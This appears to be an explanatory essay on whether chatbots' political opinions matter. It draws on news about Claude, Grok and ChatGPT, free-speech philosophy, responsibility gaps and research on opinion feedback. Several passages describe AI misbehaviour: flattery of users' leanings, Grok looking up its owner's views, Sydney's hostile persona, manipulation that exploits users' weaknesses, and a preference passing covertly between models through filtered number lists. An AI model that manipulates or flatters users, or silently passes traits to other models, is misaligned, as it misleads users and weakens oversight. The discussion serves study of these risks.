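# Do an AI's Opinions Matter If It Can Only Talk?

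## What it means for an AI to hold an opinion and for the opinion to matter

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are AI chatbots, which answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program that a company has trained on an enormous amount of text to produce new text. Chatbots have no vote and hold no office, but very many people ask them about politics and morals, and the answers can favour one side. People disagree about whether that matters, partly because they mean different things by "matter".

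*‘Who should I vote for?’*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes how Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles County, used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during the 2026 primary. Her ballot had dozens of local contests, so she photographed it and asked, "So, who do I vote for here?" Claude declined to answer. Taylor then asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options, and in the mayor's race she wanted to help stop Spencer Pratt, the Republican. Claude told her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the city council member Nithya Raman. If Taylor followed this advice, Claude's words decided her vote for mayor, even though it could not mark the ballot itself.

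It is less clear that Claude expressed an opinion. Taylor supplied the goal, and Claude may only have worked out how to reach it. A Republican who asked how to help Pratt might have received equally practical advice. To learn whether the model favours one side, someone would have to ask about the race in many ways, while posing as different kinds of voters. An AI's opinion is therefore best understood as a tendency to favour one side of a moral or political question across many wordings and settings. Calling this an opinion does not imply that the AI is conscious. A model's leaning is the overall political direction of its answers to many questions.

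Researchers who study political opinions in models use much the same idea. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, define a model's stance as its consistency in supporting or opposing a policy. They took 239 statements from websites that match European voters with parties, for example that childcare should be free for all parents at least three days a week. They gave each statement to a model in 72 versions, including paraphrases, a negation and a reversal of meaning, and collected 30 answers to each version. The model's stance on a policy is an average of its answers between −1 and 1, with the sign flipped for statements that oppose the policy. A score near −1 or 1 means that the model consistently takes the same side, and a score near zero means that it sometimes supports the policy and sometimes opposes it.

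This repetition is necessary because a single answer depends so much on who seems to be asking. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that a model's answers shift towards the user's position when the question contains politically loaded terms or the user states their ideology. A chatbot's description of itself is no better evidence. When asked directly, ChatGPT says it has no political views, as *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) notes, but tests of its answers have tended to find a leaning to the left. A persuasive essay written at a user's request shows only that the model can write one. Anthropic calls such writing a "performative assertion", meaning that both sides know it does not directly express the speaker's own view.

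### Where a model's opinions come from

In the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real continuation more probable. Developers repeat this over a vast collection of web pages and other documents. If most of the documents that discuss free childcare are favourable, a favourable continuation becomes more likely without anyone having to insert a political view.

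Most of this text is not about politics. Roughly one in twenty documents in the training collections that Ceron and colleagues sampled took a recognisable political side. In every collection, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones, by a factor of between 1.7 and 6.3. Across eight policy areas, the balance of opinion in the text correlated strongly with the models' stances (0.88 on average, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This does not show that changing the text would change a model's stances to the same degree.

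The developer then trains the model further to behave like an assistant. The model first learns from sample conversations. People then compare two answers to the same question, and training makes answers like the preferred one more probable. If raters like a certain way of talking about immigration, the model picks that up even if nobody wrote it down as a rule. A model can also do part of the judging. Fortune (2026) reports that in Anthropic's method, the model uses a set of written principles to critique and revise its own answers during training, so that the company does not rely on human feedback alone.

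It is unclear how much of an opinion comes from the original text and how much from this later training. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked seven small models, before and after their later training, which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an invented incident. Six were close to neutral beforehand. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, went from neutral to favouring China at odds of roughly 18 to 1. The test forced a choice, and Bladon and Bent concede that the models may have had preferences before the later training that it failed to bring out.

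Their result and that of Ceron and colleagues, who found the direction of a model's stances mostly in place before any later training, may both be right. They seem to conflict, but one test concerned rival countries and the other concerned policies such as welfare and migration. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites earlier research finding that models often look fairly neutral before the later training and further left after it, but also that political orientations are already present in the original text. The safest reading is probably that the text supplies a direction on many domestic issues and that later training can strengthen it, or create a preference where none was visible.

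Written instructions are the developer's most deliberate means of control. Some are long public documents that guide training. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values that the company wants Claude to have, and Anthropic states that its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour. The counterpart from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override the hard rules, while the rest are defaults that can be changed. Objectivity is a default that only an explicit instruction can override, so a user who openly asks for a one-sided answer can often get one. OpenAI also admits that its models do not fully follow the document. Training cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to different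 behaviour later.

Other instructions take effect without any new training, through a system prompt, which is text that the developer places ahead of the user's conversation, usually out of the user's sight. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok. According to PolitiFact, the new prompt told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok had told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", according to Fortune (2025). Musk could influence Grok's opinions but not fully control them. The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok and found, as summarised by FlowingData (2025), that by July 11 xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about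 government and the economy. The answers had moved to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

The last source is whatever the chatbot looks up while it composes an answer. The Decoder describes a case in which a user asked Grok 4 about American immigration policy and its visible reasoning included the line "Searching for Elon Musk views on US immigration". Grok 4's official system prompt did not tell it to consult Musk, and xAI later said that the chatbot had stopped doing so. Outsiders can also influence what a chatbot finds. Campaign strategists have begun to publish more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points, and the political scientist Yamil Velez said in The Philadelphia Inquirer that current tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. A chatbot could come to favour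 such a candidate without any change to the model.

### Acting and influencing

Direct action means changing the world without anyone else's decision in between, as when someone casts a vote, spends money or runs code. Indirect influence works through what people believe or choose after reading the AI's words. The difference has some moral importance. Anthropic compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar, and holds the first more culpable even if both did wrong.

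The phrase "can only talk" described AI better a few years ago than it does in late 2026. AI agents, which are models connected to tools, now run code and use websites. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a volunteer in Pennsylvania who had Claude build a website where voters can look up their ballots, but the voters who want help with their own choices talk with chatbots. No AI casts a ballot, and conversation is still the main way a chatbot's opinion could have an effect in elections.

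Conversation can change someone's mind through persuasion or manipulation. Suppose a city is voting on whether to borrow money for school repairs. A chatbot tells a voter what the loan would cost a typical household each year, links to the city's estimate, and argues that the repairs will be more expensive if the city delays them. This is persuasion because the chatbot gives her reasons and evidence she can assess. She may check the figure and still vote no. Now suppose the chatbot has inferred from earlier conversations that she worries about being a bad mother, and it tells her that parents who love their children vote yes. This is manipulation because it exploits a weakness in her judgement and gives her nothing to assess.

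Both replies push towards the same vote, which may even be the right one, but they do so by different means. Anthropic's rules for Claude permit appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, and forbid techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

Real cases are often harder to classify. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), a reporter found that Claude had described a California ballot measure on campaign finance as giving candidates more funding choices, when he thought it was really about the influence of big money. A voter could assess that summary only if she already knew what it left out. Flattery is also hard to classify. Adam Johnson, who spent hours on his West Virginia ballot with ChatGPT, told NPR that "whatever you lean towards, it will speak positively about it." A person can leave such a conversation more confident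 in a view without having heard any new reason for it.

### Four senses of "matter"

Suppose a model tends to favour the death penalty. Someone who says this opinion matters could mean any of four things, and evidence about one may be irrelevant to another. For instance, proof that chatbots change no votes would answer a worry about elections but not a worry about the model's character.

An AI's opinion on the death penalty may matter because users who ask about the subject come away more favourable to the penalty, and some of them vote or serve on juries. Anthropic wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views because Claude talks with a large number of people at once, so a nudge from it could affect society far more than the same nudge from one individual. In this sense, an opinion that influences nobody does not matter. How much other opinions matter depends on how stable they are,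 how far they shift people's views, and whether the shift lasts until those people vote, all of which researchers can measure.

An opinion might matter because it is an attitude that is good or bad in itself. Many people would say there is something bad about a man's private delight in the suffering of strangers, even if he never mentions it or acts on it. They could ask whether the same is true of a model that favours cruelty. But a tendency to produce certain sentences may not be an attitude at all. The definition of an opinion given above deliberately leaves this open, since a model can have opinions in that sense whether or not it has a mind.

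Employers ask job applicants about their views partly because the answers hint at how they will behave once hired. An AI's opinions may likewise hint at what it would do with power. CivAI's *AI Opinions*, a website that compares how 20 leading models answer ethical and political questions, argues that models' beliefs matter because AI systems already make decisions about hiring, finance and healthcare, and people will trust them with more important ones. For example, one might hesitate to let a model that favours the death penalty advise a parole board, even if it has only expressed that view in conversation. But opinions are useful evidence only if a model's talk predicts its conduct. CivAI's own demonstration gives some reason for doubt, because the same model answers differently when a user assigns it a different role.

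A citizen's vote counts even if her reasons are poor and it makes no difference to the result, because she has standing, a claim to be heard or counted in a collective decision. An AI's opinion would matter in this way if a poll, a company or a legislature should take it into account because the AI holds it, whether or not the opinion is useful to anyone. Anthropic says that it does not know whether Claude has moral status, meaning whether Claude's interests count for its own sake. Moral status alone would not give an AI standing, since infants have moral status and no country lets them vote. Someone who grants moral status to an AI still has to explain why its opinion should be counted.

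## The case that an AI's opinions do not matter

People who accept that chatbots favour one side of some questions may still see no reason to worry. They may think that there is nobody behind the words to have an opinion, that adults can make up their own minds about what they read, or that complaints should go to the company that built the chatbot. Someone could accept any one of these arguments and reject the other two.

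### Nobody holds the opinion

When an actor playing a tyrant praises torture on stage, the audience does not think worse of the actor. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that everything a chatbot says is like the tyrant's lines, except that there is no actor with views of his own behind them.

Shanahan and colleagues start their argument with how a developer turns a language model into a chatbot. The model only continues text, so the developer puts a passage before the user's first message that describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue, like the opening of a play. The model then produces the most plausible continuation, which is whatever such an assistant would say next. The user's messages become part of the script and can change the role. If they drift towards romance, the model may continue as a rejected lover, because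 its training text contains many such characters. This is how Shanahan and colleagues explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told users in early 2023 that it loved them. By the same process, a user who sounds like a union organiser might get a chatbot that sounds like a fellow union supporter.

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show that a chatbot, unlike an actor, has not settled on which part it is playing. A person asks the chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it from yes-or-no answers. The chatbot answers without first picking an object, keeping each answer consistent with the earlier ones. When the player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. The same may be true when someone asks a chatbot whether it secretly supports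 the death penalty. It might say yes on one try and no on another, and neither answer would reveal a view it held before the question.

The same analysis applies to plain facts. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may state that France are the champions. Shanahan and colleagues argue that it does not literally believe this but is playing a well-informed person from 2018, who would have believed it. They also deny that users who trick a chatbot into abuse or threats have uncovered its real self. The training text covers good and bad human behaviour, so the model can play both pleasant and unpleasant characters, but none of them is its "true authentic voice". If a chatbot has no beliefs about football, it presumably has none about abortion either, so there is no view for anyone to praise or condemn.

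One weakness of this argument is that Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, which have had only the first stage of training. They say it is unclear how far later training affects their picture. That uncertainty is important now because companies train their chatbots at length to play one particular character. Shanahan and colleagues suggest generating an answer many times to check how settled it is. Answers that a model is making up will vary widely, while those of a character with a fixed piece of (possibly wrong) information will mostly agree. Ceron and colleagues measured political stances in much this way. A model can be consistent even if the opinion belongs only to a character, and researchers disagree about how often models are that consistent.

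The best reply accepts the role-play view in full but denies that it makes the opinion harmless. Suppose a printer's mistake drops one candidate from a voter guide. She may lose votes even though nobody judged her unworthy of a mention. Shanahan and colleagues make a similar point about chatbots that can use email or bank accounts. Someone deceived into sending real money would take little comfort in knowing that the chatbot was only playing a role. The same is true of a voter whom a chatbot has misled about the cost of repairing her city's schools.

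### The listener decides

If a voter reads what a chatbot says, thinks about it and chooses badly, one might hold that the choice is her own doing. Philosophers of free speech have developed this argument most carefully, and much of their version goes back to T. M. Scanlon. In *A theory of freedom of expression* (1972), he defended what he called the Millian Principle, after the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill.

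According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the principle bars a state from citing two kinds of harm as reasons to restrict speech. One is the harm that people suffer in coming to believe something false. The other is the harm that people do because the speech convinced them that an act was worth doing. If a pamphlet persuades a man that taxation is theft and he stops paying, the state may punish him for not paying, but it may not cite the lost revenue as a reason to ban the pamphlet. It may still stop someone from shouting the pamphlet's contents through a loudspeaker at three in the morning, because the reason is the noise. The principle also doesn't protect someone who tells a murderer where his victim is hiding, because the murderer needed no convincing.

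Scanlon's reason was that a state must treat its citizens as autonomous, meaning responsible for their own beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* explains that a government that bans a book to keep people from its arguments treats them like children. This reasoning can apply to chatbots because it does not require a speaker with rights. The encyclopedia gives the example of a ban on Marx's *Capital*. Marx is dead, so the people with the strongest complaint are the living adults who want to read the book and judge it for themselves. The listener argument can therefore hold even if the role-play argument is right and a chatbot's words express nobody's view. A legislature would wrong users if it banned chatbots from defending abortion rights on the grounds that users might be convinced.

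Mill himself allowed an exception. In chapter 3 of *On Liberty* (1859), he considered the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor. Cohen recalls in *Mr JS Mill and the Twitterati* that many people at the time believed this because they thought the dealers pushed up prices out of greed. Mill held that the press should be free to print the opinion, but that the state may punish someone who delivers it to "an excited mob" outside a corn dealer's house. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the difference is that newspaper readers have time to discuss the charge before anyone acts on it, while a mob at the door does not.

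This example is awkward for Scanlon's principle because the man addressing the mob may do nothing except convince it, and the principle, read literally, then seems to protect him. One could answer that people in a mob are in no state to weigh what they hear. That seems right, but then the protection depends on the state of the listeners, and a defender of chatbots has to show that their users are in a good enough state to weigh what they hear.

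Like a newspaper reader, someone who asks a chatbot about a ballot measure in early October has weeks to check the answer, away from any angry crowd. But Mill also trusted the press because he expected opponents to reply in public, and he thought that the clash of opinions did most good to the "calmer and more disinterested bystander". A conversation with a chatbot has no bystanders. If a chatbot tells a user that corn dealers starve the poor, the corn dealers never find out and cannot answer. The user can ask for their side and may well get a fair account, but she has to think of asking, and the same model will write the reply.

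Scanlon later changed his mind about the basis of his principle. In *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression* (1979), he looked instead at the interests of speakers, audiences and bystanders. In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?* (2011), he calls his early appeal to autonomy a mistake and "implausibly broad". If listeners' responsibility for their own beliefs always blocked this kind of justification for restricting speech, laws against false advertising would be hard to defend. He still accepts the principle for public debate about how people should govern themselves, but now because citizens have an important interest in making up their own minds about politics, and a government with the power to suppress political falsehoods would threaten that interest. Godfrey-Smith (2026) still draws on the 1972 version in setting out an argument for wide tolerance of expression,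 while noting that Scanlon has mostly disowned it.

Scanlon's later approach has more mixed implications for chatbots. Nobody has shown that a chatbot has an interest of its own in being heard, but its users have an interest in getting information and opinions, and everyone has an interest in living in a society with healthy politics. A law that barred chatbots from discussing elections would probably damage these interests, but one that made companies disclose any political instructions they had given a chatbot might serve them by helping users decide what to think. As with a law against false advertising, the disclosure law's likely effects would need to be judged, and a government could still abuse it.

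Settling the legal question does not settle what a chatbot ought to say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people may have a moral duty to avoid some harmful speech even where it would be too dangerous to let the state enforce that duty. Someone who talks a friend into driving home drunk has done wrong, even though the friend made the decision. Similarly, a company cannot defend a slanted chatbot just by pointing out that its users are adults.

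The argument also assumes that listeners can weigh what they hear, and hidden slants make that harder. A voter who picks up a party's leaflet knows who wrote it and discounts it accordingly, but she cannot do this with a chatbot whose leaning she does not know. Grok's users in July 2025, for example, could not tell from its answers that xAI had just changed its instructions. This is a better objection than the general one that people reason badly. There is plenty of evidence that they do, but they reason just as badly about newspapers and speeches, so that objection would also count against free speech among humans.

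The listener argument is therefore stronger for some users than for others. Mia Taylor had told Claude what she wanted to achieve, so she could judge its advice against goals of her own. A voter who asks for a neutral summary of a ballot measure may reason perfectly well and still be misled, because she relies on the chatbot to tell her what there is to weigh. (Some people also think that listeners are safe because campaigns barely move votes, but that is a claim about evidence and not about responsibility.)

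### The opinion belongs to the company

One argument is that a chatbot is like a printing press. When a newspaper endorses a candidate, readers who object write to the editor, not to the press. Likewise, if Grok endorses a policy, the opinion belongs to xAI, or to whoever set Grok up to say it, and they should be judged morally for it. This argument has practical appeal because a company can explain itself, apologise, pay damages and retrain its model, whereas blaming the chatbot may let the company avoid responsibility.

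In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias describes how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. They hold the operator responsible as long as the machine works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer responsible when it does not. In his example, a man who burns down his house while using a candle normally is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame. This rule works quite well for many chatbot cases. A user who asks for a one-sided essay and publishes it is responsible for it, and a campaign that builds a chatbot to praise its candidate is responsible for that praise. A slant in ordinary answers that nobody asked for in the conversation is more like the exploding candle, so complaints about it should go to the developer.

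But developers do not fully choose their models' opinions. Some of Grok's answers moved left after xAI's changes in 2025, and it would be odd to call that shift the company's opinion. Part of a model's leaning probably comes from the documents it was trained on, many of them written by people who had no chatbot in mind.

Matthias thought that this kind of problem would defeat the ordinary rule entirely. He argued that someone is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. A traditional programmer wrote every line and could find and correct any error. The maker of a neural network, the kind of program that underlies today's chatbots, trains it on examples, and the result is a large table of numbers that nobody can read as rules. Matthias described this as a change from coder to "creator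 of software organisms".

Matthias gave the example of an elevator system that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings in use. Matthias argued that nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, and he called such cases a responsibility gap. He did not expect society to give up such machines. He noted that when an accident is nobody's fault, society shares the cost through taxes and insurance. But it is hard to see what an insurer could pay to voters who had read a slanted account of a ballot measure.

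The responsibility gap seems smaller for political leanings than for elevators. Matthias's hardest cases are machines that keep learning while in use, but a company usually leaves a chatbot's internal numbers fixed between releases, so it can test the same model that the public will use. Matthias thought that statistical knowledge, such as knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance, could not rule out errors or help decide who is responsible for one. But a leaning is a statistical fact about many answers. A developer may be unable to foresee what its chatbot will tell one voter about one tariff, but it can find out whether the chatbot's answers on tariffs tend to favour one side. A developer that does not check has a weaker excuse than the elevator manufacturer. Matthias allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning,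 and a developer that finds a leaning and does not disclose it is open to the same charge.

Philosophers writing after Matthias have distinguished several gaps where he saw one. The gap he described is mainly about culpability, the risk that nobody can fairly be blamed. Other gaps concern whether anyone must explain what happened and whether anyone has a duty to prevent it next time. A developer that neither intended nor could have foreseen a slant might escape blame but still owe the public an explanation and a repair. Other philosophers deny that there is any gap. They argue that a machine has no right to act freely on its own, so whoever uses it to pursue a goal takes on responsibility before the machine does anything. This argument works for a campaign or a business that puts a chatbot in front of voters, but it works badly for a voter who merely asks a question, since it would make her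 responsible for misleading herself.

Being responsible for an opinion is different from holding it. A dog's owner may have to pay a visitor's medical bills after a bite, even if the owner never wanted the dog to bite anyone. Likewise, a company can be responsible for a leaning in its AI that the company does not share and tried to remove. It therefore seems right that most complaints should go to the company, but wrong to treat the opinion as simply the company's own.

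### Which senses of "matter" the arguments defeat

If the role-play argument succeeds, an AI's opinion cannot matter as an attitude that is good or bad in itself, because nobody has the attitude. It cannot matter through standing either, because there is nobody with a claim to be heard that a legislature could recognise. It would still matter through its influence on users. Its value as evidence of what the AI would do with power depends on how fixed the character is. A chatbot's remarks about the death penalty may be good evidence of how the same model would advise a parole board if training has fixed one character that the model plays in both settings, but they are weak evidence if every new script brings a new character.

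The listener argument applies only to influence, because the other three senses in which an AI's opinions could matter do not depend on anyone being convinced. Even on influence, the argument is weaker than it first appears. At most, it shows that the state may not silence a chatbot for being convincing and that a voter who takes bad advice is responsible for her vote, but the advice would still have changed that vote.

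If the opinion belongs to the company, any good or bad attitude is the company's, so the AI's character is no longer in question. The AI's claim to standing also fails, because the company's owners and employees can already vote as citizens, and counting their chatbot's opinion would count theirs twice. Influence matters as much as before, and perhaps more, because a few companies would be putting their own political views to a very large number of voters. The opinion would also still be evidence of how the AI would act, since a parole board that relied on the model would get the same advice whoever was to blame for it.

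## The case that they matter through the people they influence

If a chatbot's answer leaves one voter slightly more favourable to rent control, that hardly matters. The case for taking AI opinions seriously depends on how many people get a similar answer and whether later models learn from what those people write.

### The argument from AI character

The philosopher William MacAskill and Tom Davidson work at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to handle the arrival of very powerful AI. In *The importance of AI character* (2026), they argue that few things will affect the future as much as the characters companies give their AIs. By character they mean an AI's stable dispositions in situations that call for ethical judgement, including any that come from a system prompt. Examples include honesty, obedience and a tendency to favour one side of a moral question.

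MacAskill and Davidson predict that as AI improves, it will advise presidents and chief executives, draft laws and produce much of the news. They use Churchill to show how much can depend on one person's decision. After the fall of France in 1940, he refused to negotiate with Hitler, although there were strong arguments for doing so. If an AI had been his closest adviser, preparing his briefings and helping him reason, its character might have changed what he did. A handful of companies currently have great freedom to decide what their AIs are like, as if they were choosing the future workforce for all of humanity. MacAskill and Davidson argue that this choice will have large effects, but they do not say which character is best.

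Much of MacAskill and Davidson's argument concerns AIs that can act. In one of their scenarios, a general tells an AI to build a regiment that is loyal only to him, and the AI either obeys or refuses and reports him. An AI that can only talk never faces that choice, but it can still advise powerful people and talk with the public, such as when a user asks how to vote or whether the AI is conscious. Each conversation may change little, but MacAskill and Davidson expect hundreds of millions of them. They also warn that a government may treat a foreign AI as a threat if it believes the AI carries the values of one company or country. The AI's opinions could then help cause a conflict even if they persuaded no one.

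The main objection they consider is that companies have less freedom than it seems. A chatbot that annoys its users will lose them to a competitor, and many users will be able to customise their AI anyway. Instructions narrow the options further. Suppose the head of an AI company asks an AI how much computing power to spend on safety research. The AI might nudge her, but she makes the decision. Market pressure and her own priorities will probably influence her far more than the AI does.

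MacAskill and Davidson accept that these pressures are strong but think they leave room for choice. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already behave differently while competing for the same customers. Instructions leave room too, because people often don't know exactly what they want. Someone who asks whom to vote for may have only weak views and no fixed way of thinking the question through, so she would be happy with many different answers. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill says an AI asked a moral question could tell the user to look into her heart, decline to advise her, set out the arguments other people have made, or work through her own considerations with her. He thinks the choice between these replies makes almost no commercial difference, although they could leave people with quite different views.

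Their other replies concern timing. Constitutional crises are too rare for customers to punish a company whose AI handles one badly, so the company could improve its AI's behaviour there at little cost. Governments will make demands once AI is powerful enough to threaten them, and it would be better to negotiate those demands in advance. Early choices may also last. If people get used to AIs that do whatever they are told, they will think an AI that questions a request is broken, and companies will build what people expect.

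The point about voters with weak views seems the strongest of these, because an AI's opinion is most likely to move them. The claim that early choices last is more speculative. MacAskill and Davidson support it partly by noting that public attitudes can change a great deal, as they did towards nuclear power and the pesticide DDT. But if attitudes change that easily, the expectations that early chatbots create could also disappear. MacAskill's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised the further problem that once governments and very rich people see how much an AI's character affects what the public believes, they will try to control it. MacAskill agreed that this reduces the value of working on AI character now. But it does not make AI opinions matter less, since people would try to control them only because they have an effect.

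### One adviser in many conversations

A popular chatbot reaches more people than most newspaper columnists, and it can talk with each of them privately for hours, as a tutor would. Because these conversations are private, outsiders can't easily read and correct them as they can a column. The chatbot also brings the same dispositions to every conversation, so if it leans one way, its effects add up, whereas the leanings of many separate advisers partly cancel.

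Suppose 10,000 undecided voters each ask for advice on whether their city should borrow money for school repairs. Each adviser's slight lean raises or lowers the chance of a yes vote by 5 percentage points, an illustrative figure rather than a measurement. If each voter asks a different person, and each of these people is independently as likely to lean yes as no, most of the effects cancel. The typical net effect is 5% of the square root of 10,000, or 5 votes. If all the voters ask the same chatbot, the effects add up to 500 votes in the direction it leans.

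Human advisers are not really independent, so this comparison understates their net effect. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make this point about hiring, where critics worry that every employer will come to use the same algorithm. Human recruiters also tend to make the same mistakes as one another, such as overrating attractive candidates, because they share a culture and much of their information. If the leanings of any two human advisers had a correlation of just 0.1, their typical net effect would rise from 5 votes to about 158. The chatbot would then have about three times the effect of the human advisers, instead of a hundred times.

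Voters can also choose among rival chatbots, so someone who dislikes Grok's politics can switch to Claude. If four equally popular chatbots leaned independently, the typical net effect would fall from 500 votes to 250. But different companies may produce similar models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The questions had correct answers, so the result does not show that the models share political opinions. If the leanings of the four chatbots had a correlation of 0.5, the typical net effect would be about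 395 votes.

People could also choose chatbots that already agree with them. The chatbots' influence on the vote on school repairs would then largely cancel out, but each side might become surer of itself. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, where they argue that adapting models to each user only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

### Feedback between people and models

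If chatbots change what people write and which answers they prefer, later models will learn from the changed opinions, because both go into training. Two equations can illustrate this, with invented numbers. Let h be the public's average support for rent control, from 0 to 100, and let m be the support in a model's answers. In each round, a new model comes out. People move a fraction a of the way towards the model, and the model moves a fraction b of the way towards people:

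next h = h + a·(m − h)

next m = m + b·(h − m)

Each round closes part of the gap between them. People cover a share a/(a + b) of the gap and the model covers the rest, so both settle at (b·h₀ + a·m₀)/(a + b), where h₀ and m₀ are their starting views. Suppose people start at 40, the model starts at 60, and a is 0.02. If b is 0.5, both settle at about 41, and the model's starting view gets about 4% of the weight. If b is 0.02, they settle at 50, and the model's starting view gets half the weight. So a model can move people a long way even if they follow it very slowly, as long as it follows them just as slowly. But with both fractions at 0.02, closing 90% of the gap takes 57 rounds, or about 14 years at four new models a year.

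The realistic value of b is hard to determine. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who discussed a motion with a chatbot barely changed their opinions compared with people who only read statements about it, while the chatbot moved clearly towards the stance opposite its own. That looks like a small a and a large b. But b describes what happens when a developer trains a new model, and a chatbot's concession in one conversation need not affect the next. A developer could set b to zero by holding every new model to the same position, and people would then end up at the model's view however small a was. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) analyses a related case, in which a biased AI that never changes alters the messages people send each other, and the effect of its bias grows as they form opinions together.

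The two equations treat the public as one person, so they leave out how people influence one another. They also ignore evidence, such as news that rent control has failed in another city, and assume that only public opinion changes the model's view. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) studied models that discussed contested topics with one another. Averaging each other's views explained part of how their opinions changed, but adding a bias that depended on the model and the topic made the predictions much better. If training pushed the model up by one extra point every round, the two views would keep rising instead of settling. With both fractions at 0.02, they would eventually rise together by half a point a round until they reached the end of the scale.

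People can also become too confident, which is the main concern of Qiu and colleagues. They define lock-in as one set of beliefs becoming and staying dominant while the alternatives fade. In their mathematical model, an AI and its users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user makes her own imperfect measurements and tells the AI what she believes. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. Each user treats the report as independent evidence, although it partly contains her own earlier belief, so she counts that belief twice. The AI then learns from her inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone else.

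Whether this leads the group astray depends on trust. A trust level of 1 means treating someone else's belief as no less reliable than one's own, and a lower number means discounting it. Qiu and colleagues multiply the number of users by the AI's trust in each user and by each user's trust in the AI. They prove that the group settles on the truth if the product is 1 or less and never does if it is above 1. With 100 users, trust levels just above 0.1 in both directions are enough to cause lock-in. Lock-in is still not certain for a chatbot with millions of users, because people may give each voice less weight as the crowd grows.

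Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, each playing a person with a view taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert who summarised everyone's views and reported them back. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme. One topic was whether people would remember the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals by not retiring. On a scale from 0 to 1, views started out balanced around 0.5 and ended at about 0.9. Simple averaging could not have produced that shift. But the simulated people were language models with instructions on how far to trust the expert, so the result may reflect how models behave more than how people do.

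For evidence about real people, Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the concepts were in users' messages across about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT's models over a year. On moral, political and religious subjects, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the older GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three version changes they could test, as one would expect if new models were reinforcing common ideas. When they followed the heaviest users individually, they found declines after new versions on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. Variety can also fall without people agreeing more, since they can write about fewer subjects and still disagree about all of them.

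### How an opinion can pass into later models

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a broader change in culture. They treat ideas a little like species, which spread or die out depending on how well they reproduce. Until now, every idea has needed people to carry it, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now also write, select and pass on ideas. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this will favour ideas that AIs can easily reproduce, whether or not those ideas are good for people.

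*Gradual Disempowerment* gives the example of the Bing chatbot that reportedly told users it loved them, and whose volatile and sometimes hostile persona called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, journalists wrote about them, and this text became part of the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, easily falls into Sydney-like behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but a chatbot's political opinions could spread in the same way if enough people quoted them. The rest of the paper's argument goes much further, to a future in which people lose control of the economy and the state as well as culture. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Sydney's influence on later models does not depend on that assumption,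 because it has already happened.

A preference may even pass between models through text that never mentions it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked to name its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats, as enthusiastically as the teacher does. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found a similar effect with ordinary prose. A student picked up a liking for tigers from text that the teacher had only paraphrased, even after the researchers had filtered it strictly.

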